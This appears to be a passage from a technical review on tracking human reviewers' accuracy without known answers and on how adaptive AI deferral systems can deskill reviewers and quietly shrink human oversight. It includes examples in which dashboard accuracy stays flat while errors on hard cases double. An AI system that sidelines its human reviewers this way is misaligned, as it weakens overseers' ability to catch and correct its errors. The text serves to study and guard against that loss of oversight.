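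Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, and reviewers with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% answer "yes", "no" and "no". The products are 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 for "yes" and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 for "no", so "yes" has a probability of 49%. In the next round, the first reviewer gets credit for 0.49 of a right answer. If that reviewer's accuracy has fallen to 70%, the probability of "yes" is 20%. A model that still uses the old accuracy therefore gives the reviewer too much credit and underestimates the decline.

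*Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (Simpson, Roberts and colleagues, 2012) applies a Bayesian version to Galaxy Zoo Supernovae, a project in which volunteers judge whether images show exploding stars. This version adds prior counts to each volunteer's confusion matrix, so that having only a few answers doesn't produce an extreme estimate. In a test with 963 objects and 1,705 volunteers, it separated supernovae from other objects far better than averaging the volunteers' scores, which was the project's method at the time. The test did use some correct answers, since the method was given the true labels of four fifths of the objects and inferred the rest.

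The confusion matrices also showed that several hundred volunteers answered "not a supernova" to almost everything. In one part of the analysis, about 90% of the classifications were of objects that weren't supernovae, so someone with this habit would be right about 90% of the time.

### Letting accuracy change

Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, treat each annotator's accuracy as a hidden quantity that moves in small random steps,

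xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where εₜ is random noise. They track it with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses at the current accuracy, each with a weight. After every answer, guesses that explain it well gain weight.

Suppose the filter gives equal weight to two guesses about a reviewer's accuracy, 90% and 70%. If the reviewer is wrong on a case whose answer is known, the weight on the 70% guess rises from 50% to 75%. If the answer is unknown but colleagues' answers make "yes" 80% likely, a "no" from the reviewer raises that weight from 50% to only about 59%. The filter can still track the reviewer's accuracy without known answers, but it needs more of the reviewer's answers.

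Donmez and colleagues also used the estimates to choose whom to ask next. Their method recovered correct labels better than asking everyone and taking the majority vote, and it tracked annotators' accuracy well without any correct answers. But Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, point out that this evidence came entirely from simulation. They argue that real workers don't all follow the same simple random walk, and they use a more flexible equation,

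xₜ = c + φxₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

with separate values of c and φ for each worker. The probability of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−xₜ)). With c = 0.1 and φ = 0.9, for instance, x moves towards 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, so the worker's accuracy settles around 73%. A negative φ describes a worker who tends to alternate between right and wrong answers.

Jung and colleagues tested the model on 63 workers who had judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries, with an average of 163 judgements each. Labels based on the model's predictions matched the experts' labels 79% of the time, compared with 71% for predictions based on each worker's average accuracy so far and 59% for the workers' original labels. The 79% excludes cases on which the model was unsure, which accounts for part of the gain. The model still requires correct answers, because its input is a record of which earlier answers were right.

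The dynamic model of Simpson and colleagues, DynIBCC, combines a random walk with confusion matrices. For each correct answer and each possible response, a hidden value w follows

w_τ = w_(τ−1) + v_τ,

where v_τ is noise, and the probability of that response is e^w/(1 + e^w). A forward pass through the record updates w after each answer, and a backward pass then revises earlier estimates in the light of later answers. A live deferral system can use only the forward pass.

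Simpson and colleagues plotted the results for four volunteers who had each classified more than 20,000 objects. One moved steadily away from giving the score for a very likely supernova, and another changed suddenly and then stayed stable. The plots show that the model can describe many kinds of drift, but they didn't compare its accuracy with that of the fixed version. The clock τ advances only when a volunteer classifies something, so if a deferral system stopped consulting a reviewer, the estimate for that reviewer and its uncertainty would both stop changing.

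Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data*, need no assumption about how fast accuracy changes. They use the three-reviewer formula and choose how far back to look:

1. Calculate how often each pair agrees over the latest case, the latest 2, the latest 4, and so on.
2. Keep doubling the window until the agreement rates in the longer window differ from those in the shorter one by more than chance would explain.
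3. Apply the formula to the agreement rates in the last acceptable window.

They prove that the error is at most a constant times

(1/τ²) · min over r of [√(log(n · m/δ)/r) + total change in accuracy over the last r cases],

where n is the number of reviewers, m the number of window lengths, δ the allowed chance of failure, and τ here the least accurate reviewer's lead over 50%. The method thus does nearly as well as if it had known the best window in advance. But 1/τ² is about 6 if everyone is right at least 90% of the time and 100 if one reviewer is at 60%.

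In a simulation with three labellers, two were right 90% of the time and one 60%, and which labeller was the weak one changed twice in 20,000 cases. The algorithm shortened its window after each change, with some delay. On video of tennis matches, with six computer programs as labellers, it did about as well as the best fixed window, which can't be identified without correct answers.

The stopping rule can be slow to detect a change. With the settings from these experiments, it would need about 950 cases answered by all three reviewers to detect the first reviewer's fall from 90% to 70% in the example above. That is nearly as many as the thousand cases after which the reviewer's accuracy recovers in the running example. The method also works only for yes-or-no labels.

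### Paying for overlap

These methods suit crowdsourcing, where several people usually label each item. In deferral, the model handles most cases and a single reviewer answers each of the others, so the operator can't measure agreement between reviewers without paying for second readings.

A second reading carries less information than a correct answer. If the second reader is right 80% of the time, a 20-point fall in the first reviewer's accuracy lowers the rate at which the two agree by only 12 points. The table applies the earlier counting formula to a fall from 90% to 70%, assuming the second reader's accuracy doesn't change.

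| Compared with | Agreement before | Agreement after | Cases needed on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | 90% | 70% | about 18 |
| Reader at 95% | 86% | 68% | about 30 |
| Reader at 90% | 82% | 66% | about 46 |
| Reader at 80% | 74% | 62% | about 107 |
| Reader at 60% | 58% | 54% | about 1,200 |

When a reader is 80% accurate, one known answer is worth about six second readings. A planted case therefore takes less work unless preparing it takes as much work as more than about five readings. When a reader is 95% accurate, second readings take less work if preparing a planted case takes more than about two thirds of the work of one reading. Operators can reuse planted cases for other reviewers, which reduces the preparation per reviewer, but second readings can also correct mistakes on real cases.

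The operator needs a third opinion to tell which of two reviewers has changed. The model's answer can serve as that opinion without adding another reviewer, since the model can answer every case. But deferred cases tend to be the hard ones, and if the model is right on only 60% of them, its agreement with a reviewer gives almost no information about that reviewer's accuracy, as the last row shows.

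In a large team, each pair of reviewers also shares few cases. Twenty reviewers form 190 pairs, so 500 second readings give each pair fewer than three shared cases on average. The Dawid–Skene model uses these readings more efficiently because it compares each reviewer with an estimated answer instead of with one colleague. It can therefore use all of a reviewer's shared cases together, an average of 50 per reviewer.

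*Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) addresses when to request another expert's opinion. It notes that most crowdsourcing methods need all the data in advance, need some knowledge of the experts' accuracy, or pick one annotator instead of building a consensus. Its method processes cases as they arrive, needs no knowledge of the experts' accuracy, and builds a consensus. However, if such a system requests extra opinions mainly on difficult cases, agreement on the cases that several experts review will understate their usual accuracy.

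An operator with a few known answers can use them alongside overlap, where several people answer the same questions. In *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, Jung and Lease compared using all the known answers at the start with spreading them over time for periodic updates, and found that spreading them tended to work better.

### Language models as second readers

A language model costs much less than a second human annotator. *OLAF* (2025), a framework for labelling with language models in software research, treats people and models as the same kind of annotator and still recommends Dawid–Skene and its relatives for combining their labels. It lists drift as something to measure, but uses the term for how much a model's answers vary with the prompt or context. The 1979 Dawid–Skene model therefore remains in use. The recent deferral method of Mou and colleagues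 doesn't replace it, because that method needs someone to verify the reviewer's answers.

*Beyond frequency measures* (2026) compared the judgments of three language models (GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3) with those of experts on whether scientific terms had changed meaning. Experts agreed with one another no more often than with the models, yet the paper concludes that the models' labels weren't stable enough to replace human ones. On astrophysics terms, the models agreed with each other only 59% of the time on average. All three are well behind today's strongest models, so newer ones may do better.

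*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that a provider may change a model without changing its name. If a deferral system used such a model as its second reader, every reviewer's agreement with it could shift on the same day. The operator should therefore check the model first when agreement shifts for all reviewers at once.

The same paper points out that language models may share errors. Astronomers met this problem with smaller neural networks. *A Bayesian Approach to Strong Lens Finding* (2023) combined several networks with volunteers to search for galaxies that bend the light of objects behind them. Two networks with the same architecture and similar training data gave the most similar rankings, while the volunteers' rankings were nearly unrelated to the networks'. A method that assumed independence could have counted much the same information several times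 and let the networks outweigh the volunteers, so the researchers also used a method that accounts for the dependence.

### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

Reviewers may also agree because they have all seen the same suggestion. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025), experts recorded details of events, such as the country and the number of people killed. When they saw a language model's suggestions, they adopted about two thirds of them overall and 92% of those for the country. They also agreed with one another more. This shows that agreement can rise without any gain in skill, but not that the experts became less accurate, since the suggestions may often have been right.

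The following example shows how wrong the estimates can be. Suppose three reviewers are each right on 90% of deferred yes-or-no cases, and the model is right on 70%. At first the reviewers work alone. Later the system displays the model's suggestion, and each reviewer independently copies it on a random 80% of cases.

| | Reviewers work alone | Reviewers copy 80% of suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' true accuracy | 90% | 74% |
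| Agreement between two reviewers | 82% | 88% |
| Reviewers' accuracy, estimated from agreement | 90% | 94% |
| Agreement between a reviewer and the model | 66% | 93% |
| Model's true accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Model's accuracy, estimated from agreement | 70% | 99% |

The reviewers' accuracy falls by 16 points, but the estimate of it rises by 4. The model appears almost perfect because the method infers the answers that best explain the pattern of agreement, and those are now the model's suggestions instead of the correct answers. A deferral system that used these figures would stop consulting the reviewers, although the model is still wrong on 30% of cases.

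The same thing can happen without a model. If a confusing guideline leads all the reviewers to the same wrong answer on 15% of cases, and they are still right 90% of the time on the rest, their accuracy falls to 76.5% while agreement rises from 82% to about 85%. Second readers who can see the first reader's decision, as many could in the English screening trial, may also copy it.

Difficult cases cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose two reviewers are always right on half the cases and right 70% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is 85%, but they agree on 79% of cases, so the formula gives an estimate of 88%. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (2022), which describes a system used at Meta, reduces this problem by letting each labeller's accuracy depend on a classifier's score for the item. A deferral system already has such a score for every case.

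### Checking for shared errors

With three reviewers, the equations always have as many unknowns as agreement rates, so they can't reveal shared errors. A fourth reviewer makes a test possible. If errors are independent, then

C₁₂ · C₃₄ = C₁₃ · C₂₄ = C₁₄ · C₂₃.

If four independent reviewers are each 90% accurate, each product is 0.41. If the first two trained together and agree on 90% of cases instead of 82%, the first product rises to 0.51 and the others stay at 0.41. But the test misses errors that everyone shares equally, so the three reviewers and the model in the copying example would pass it.

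The operator can detect copying by hiding the model's suggestion on a random sample of cases. The reviewers in the example would agree with the model on 93% of cases when they see its suggestion and 66% when they don't. Fifty cases of each kind would usually be enough to show the difference, and the operator doesn't need to know the correct answer to any of them. This test wouldn't detect the confusing guideline, which affects reviewers whether or not they see a suggestion.

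Cases with known answers can reveal either problem. On 40 such cases, the copying reviewers would score about 74%, give or take 7 points, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 94%. The operator could also attach wrong suggestions to planted cases. A reviewer who copies 80% of suggestions would agree with about 82% of the wrong ones, compared with 10% for a reviewer who ignores suggestions.

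## Can adaptive deferral reduce human oversight without anyone noticing?

A deferral system measures a reviewer's accuracy to decide how many cases to send them. If the reviewer needs practice to stay accurate, that decision also affects how accurate they will be later. A temporary dip can then start a loop:

1. The reviewer's accuracy falls below the model's for a passing reason, such as illness or unfamiliar viewing software.
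2. The system detects the fall and defers fewer cases.
3. The reviewer gets less practice and loses skill.
4. The passing cause ends, but the reviewer is now less accurate than before the dip.
5. The system defers even fewer cases, and the reviewer loses more skill.

Incomplete learning can start this loop or speed it up, but the loop can also occur when each decision to defer less is correct on up-to-date evidence.

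### Two self-sustaining outcomes

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and a reviewer's long-run accuracy depends on the share s of cases that the system defers:

accuracy = 0.70 + 0.25s.

Whether the system defers everything or nothing, its current policy remains the better choice, because the reviewer is right 95% of the time in the first case and the reviewer's accuracy settles at 70% in the second. The two accuracies are equal at s = 0.40.

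A temporary dip in the reviewer's accuracy can move the system from the first outcome to the second. Suppose the reviewer's skill moves a tenth of the way towards its long-run level each week. The system defers every case until new software temporarily lowers the reviewer's accuracy by 20 points, to 75%. The reviewer is then less accurate than the model, so the system stops deferring.

| Weeks without deferred cases | Reviewer's accuracy if the software problem ends now |
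|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 8 | 81% |
| 12 | 77% |
| 26 | 72% |

If the problem ends within eight weeks and the system detects this, it starts deferring again and the reviewer returns to 95%. After nine weeks, the reviewer is less accurate than the model even without the problem. A system that runs no audits would keep its old estimate of 75%. That estimate is far too low if the problem ends after a week, but by week 16 the reviewer's accuracy has fallen below 75%.

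Auditing 10% of cases gives the reviewer a little practice, which postpones the point of no return from nine weeks to eleven. In the long run, the audit correctly measures the reviewer's accuracy at 72.5%, which is below 80%, so the system still keeps the other 90% of cases. The audit can correct a wrong estimate of the reviewer's accuracy, but it doesn't provide enough practice to raise that accuracy to 80%.

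A deferral floor is a minimum share of cases that the system sends to the reviewer regardless of its estimates. The table shows where the example settles if the system starts from the low outcome.

| Floor | Reviewer's accuracy at the floor | Long-run accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 80% |
| 10% | 72.5% | 79.25% |
| 20% | 75% | 79% |
| 30% | 77.5% | 79.25% |
| 40% | 80% | 80% |
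| 50% | 82.5% | 95%, because the system returns to deferring everything |

A floor below 40% lowers accuracy without restoring the reviewer's lead over the model. A floor slightly above 40% might also fail in practice, because the system has to detect that lead. By the counting formula used earlier, detecting even the 2.5-point lead at a floor of 50% takes about 2,000 answers.

The operator could instead defer every case to the reviewer for a while. Starting at 72.5% accuracy, the reviewer would become more accurate than the model after about four weeks. At 1,000 cases a week, this would cause about 170 extra errors, which the reviewer would offset by the tenth week by making fewer errors than the model would have. A system that always picks whoever is currently more accurate would never do this, because the reviewer starts out less accurate.

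### How much depends on the curve

The 40% threshold comes from the assumed straight line. Suppose accuracy still runs from 70% to 95%, but the first few cases provide most of the benefit:

accuracy = 0.70 + 0.25(1 − e^(−20s)).

In that case the threshold is below 3%, and a 10% audit keeps the reviewer about 92% accurate, so the audit alone would end the loop. If a reviewer without practice were still right 82% of the time, the low outcome would not exist.

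*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a more general version of the loop. In its model, a person gains skill on tasks they do alone and loses it on tasks they delegate to an AI. If the share of tasks delegated is fixed, skill settles at a single level. If the person delegates more whenever the AI does better, there are two stable outcomes, one with high skill and little delegation and one with low skill and heavy delegation. Small differences in initial skill or reliance can determine which one the person reaches. Delegation in this model responds to the person's true skill, so the low-skill outcome can occur even with perfect information. A more capable AI makes that outcome reachable from more starting points.

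With a fixed delegated share p, long-run skill in their main model is

(1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp),

where Δ is the strength of forgetting. Fitting this shape between 70% and 95% in the example, with their default of Δ = 2, raises the threshold from 40% to 57%. Huang and Vishnoi still found two outcomes when they tried other loss functions, several skills at once, and people who learn from the AI's output. They present the model as a qualitative account and have not fitted it to human data.

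Whether the reviewer can recover also depends on the model of human skill. In *The enrichment paradox* (2026), people learn in proportion to the skill they still have, so someone who has lost nearly all of it can't relearn even if the AI is withdrawn. In the straight-line example, the reviewer can recover after four weeks of full deferral.

### Evidence from colonoscopy

The most direct evidence on unaided skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the tool arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become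 cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% across 648 examinations done without the tool. Patients' age and sex did not explain the fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The patients may still have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists and nearly doubled their examinations. Nobody knows how many adenomas these patients had, so the detection rate may have fallen because there were fewer to find. Even with the tool, the endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. A change in patients could explain the lower rates both with and without the tool, but so could a loss of vigilance that the tool only partly made up for. The two centres with the highest initial rates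 also had the largest falls, which may be partly regression to the mean.

In a reply under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who use a reliable tool may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues responded that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

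A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with an AI tool. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before | With the tool | After its removal |
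|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. The confidence intervals exclude a lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one, and the two studies measured different things. The inexperienced group may also have improved through ordinary learning over the two years, which could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish endoscopists were affected because they were still using the tool on other days, and that such an effect may fade once the tool is gone. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, but ordinary learning could have hidden a loss there too.

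The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence on clinicians' skill after AI exposure only in the Polish study. Another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, also counts a prospective trial that found no change and calls the evidence inconsistent. Even less is known about beginners who train with AI from the start. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of five trials, names beginners' later performance without AI as the priority for research.

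These studies cover only part of the loop. The AI assisted the endoscopists but didn't take patients away from them, and the Polish group did more examinations than before. Deferral, by contrast, changes how many cases a person handles.

### Has anyone observed the whole loop?

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted skill at a manual landing approach better than total experience did. The study was observational, so pilots who had flown more recently may have differed in other ways. Gan and Gan also cite earlier research that found unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones, which would matter for reviewers who read scans or judge posts.

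Nobody appears to have shown the whole loop in a deployed deferral system. Gan and Gan conclude that none of the evidence they review isolates the effect of reduced practice on later unaided detection, or shows how long retraining takes. Mou and colleagues' adaptive system has run only with simulated experts and recorded answers. Researchers would have to record the deferral share and the reviewers' unaided accuracy over many months to observe the loop, and ideally vary the deferral share at random.

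### Why a dashboard can look normal

In the two-outcome example, overall accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, which an operator who sees the correct answers would notice. The loss is easier to miss if reviewers handle only a small share of cases. Suppose the system keeps 9,500 routine cases a month and defers 500 hard ones, then stops deferring the hard cases after reviewers' accuracy dips, just as developers release a slightly better model.

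| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 9,500 routine cases | 475 (model, 95% right) | 400 (model, 95.8% right) |
| Errors on 500 hard cases | 75 (reviewer, 85% right) | 150 (model, 70% right) |
| Overall accuracy | 94.5% | 94.5% |

Errors on hard cases have doubled, but the headline figure is the same. If correct labels come only from reviewers, the operator can't count the 150 errors, because nobody reviews the cases the system keeps. Some training methods make this worse. Leitão and colleagues explain that a classifier trained jointly with its deferral policy can end up poorly trained on the cases it is likely to defer, so it may be especially inaccurate on those cases when the system starts keeping them.

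The reviewer's record can look reliable for months after it has gone out of date. An accuracy of 71% measured on 300 answers has a standard error of 2.6 points, and a dashboard would still show both numbers eight months later if the reviewer had answered nothing new. If accuracy typically moves up or down at random by three points a month, the real uncertainty by then is about nine points.

Gan and Gan show in a simulation that an organisation can catch most errors in routine work but miss many when its automated checker fails. The organisation decides how much to spend on human skill, given that the checker sometimes fails. With the least informative checker, it catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when the checker first fails. With the most informative one, it catches 99.3% and then 21.5%, because it no longer pays for routine practice. Staff begin to relearn at once,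 and the gap between the two catch rates during failure shrinks from 53 points to 6 over ten periods. The organisation foresees all this and still saves money on average. These results come from a model with assumed parameters, and nobody has measured such figures in a real organisation.

### Measures that would reveal the loop

| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Date and number of the answers behind each accuracy estimate | an estimate drives decisions although no new answers have arrived for months |
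| Deferral share for each reviewer and type of case | one type of case drops towards zero while the overall share barely moves |
| Disagreement on audited kept cases, and who was right | the reviewer wins fewer of the disagreements |
| Model's accuracy on a random sample of kept cases | accuracy falls on a type of case that no reviewer now sees |
| Reviewers' unaided accuracy on new cases | accuracy falls between tests of equal difficulty |

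The disagreement rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewer or the model has become less accurate. On yes-or-no cases with independent errors, a reviewer who is right 95% of the time disagrees with a model that is right 80% of the time on 23% of cases, and is right in 83% of those disagreements. If the reviewer's accuracy is 72.5%, they disagree on 36.5% of cases and are right in only 40% of them. The rate would also rise if the model got worse, so someone has to check which of the two was right when they disagreed.

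If reviewers see the model's suggestion, they may disagree with it less often because they have stopped checking it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) therefore proposes tracking review time as well. Reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay constant suggest that reviewers are paying less attention.

Gan and Gan recommend testing people without the AI on new cases, including planted errors, and converting the results into d′, the measure of skill introduced earlier. With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, d′ has a standard error of about 0.25. If someone catches half of the errors at a 5% false-alarm rate, a drop of 0.25 in d′ would mean catching only about 40%. A test of this size can therefore detect a serious loss of skill, but not the small loss from a month of forgetting.

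### Deferral floors and human override

Some industries set minimum amounts of practice. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. These rules set the minimum per person, which is also a sensible way to set a deferral floor. A floor of 100 cases a week would give four reviewers 25 cases each, but 20 reviewers only five each.

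A floor intended for emergencies needs a margin, because skill keeps declining until retraining takes effect. In an example by Gan and Gan, capability falls by 10% each period and new training helps only from the fourth period after the emergency begins. The organisation must therefore start with about 1.37 times (1/0.9³) the capability it needs.

Reviewers can get some of their practice from shadow cases with feedback or from simulated cases, where their errors affect no one. Gan and Gan caution that an organisation must check whether such exercises cover the range of cases in routine work. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest scheduled periods with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

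Mou and colleagues warn that their method can reduce oversight if it judges the expert unreliable while the model is making mistakes. They want experts to remain able to override it. An override helps only if experts can see the cases the model keeps and have time to check them. A second safeguard would be to require a manager's approval before the share of any type of case deferred to experts falls below a set level. Otherwise, the method could stop deferring those cases without anyone having decided to remove the expert.

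### When fewer deferrals are right

If the model is right 96% of the time, it is more accurate than even the fully practised reviewer in the example. Sending the reviewer at least 40% of cases would then keep their accuracy at 80% but produce 6.4 more errors per 100 cases than the model alone. People affected by those errors could fairly ask how the 40% floor benefits them. Van de Sande and colleagues compare the shift of skills to what happened with calculators and autopilots, and Gan and Gan likewise see no general case for maximising the human share of work. A second automated checker may provide enough protection, or the organisation may be able to suspend the service safely while the model is down.

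However, average accuracy doesn't show how many of the model's mistakes a reviewer can catch. Suppose the model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, the reviewer is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The reviewer would catch 14 of the model's 20 mistakes but wrongly dispute 24 of its 80 correct answers, leaving 38 disagreements for a third person to settle. This could be worthwhile for cancer scans but far too expensive for spam.

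Reviewers also provide protection in conditions that the accuracy figures don't yet cover. If a new scanner lowers the model's accuracy from 80% to 60%, a hospital with a practised radiologist can fall back on 95% accuracy, while a hospital that has stopped deferring can fall back on only 70%. The value of this protection depends on how often such failures occur and how much harm they do. In Gan and Gan's simulation, guaranteeing that staff could catch at least half of all errors during any failure raised the organisation's costs by about 15% with the best checker and did not raise them with the two weaker ones.

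The law can require human oversight even where the model is more accurate on average. Gan and Gan point out that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, and requires oversight to be assigned to people with the necessary competence and training. The Act doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.
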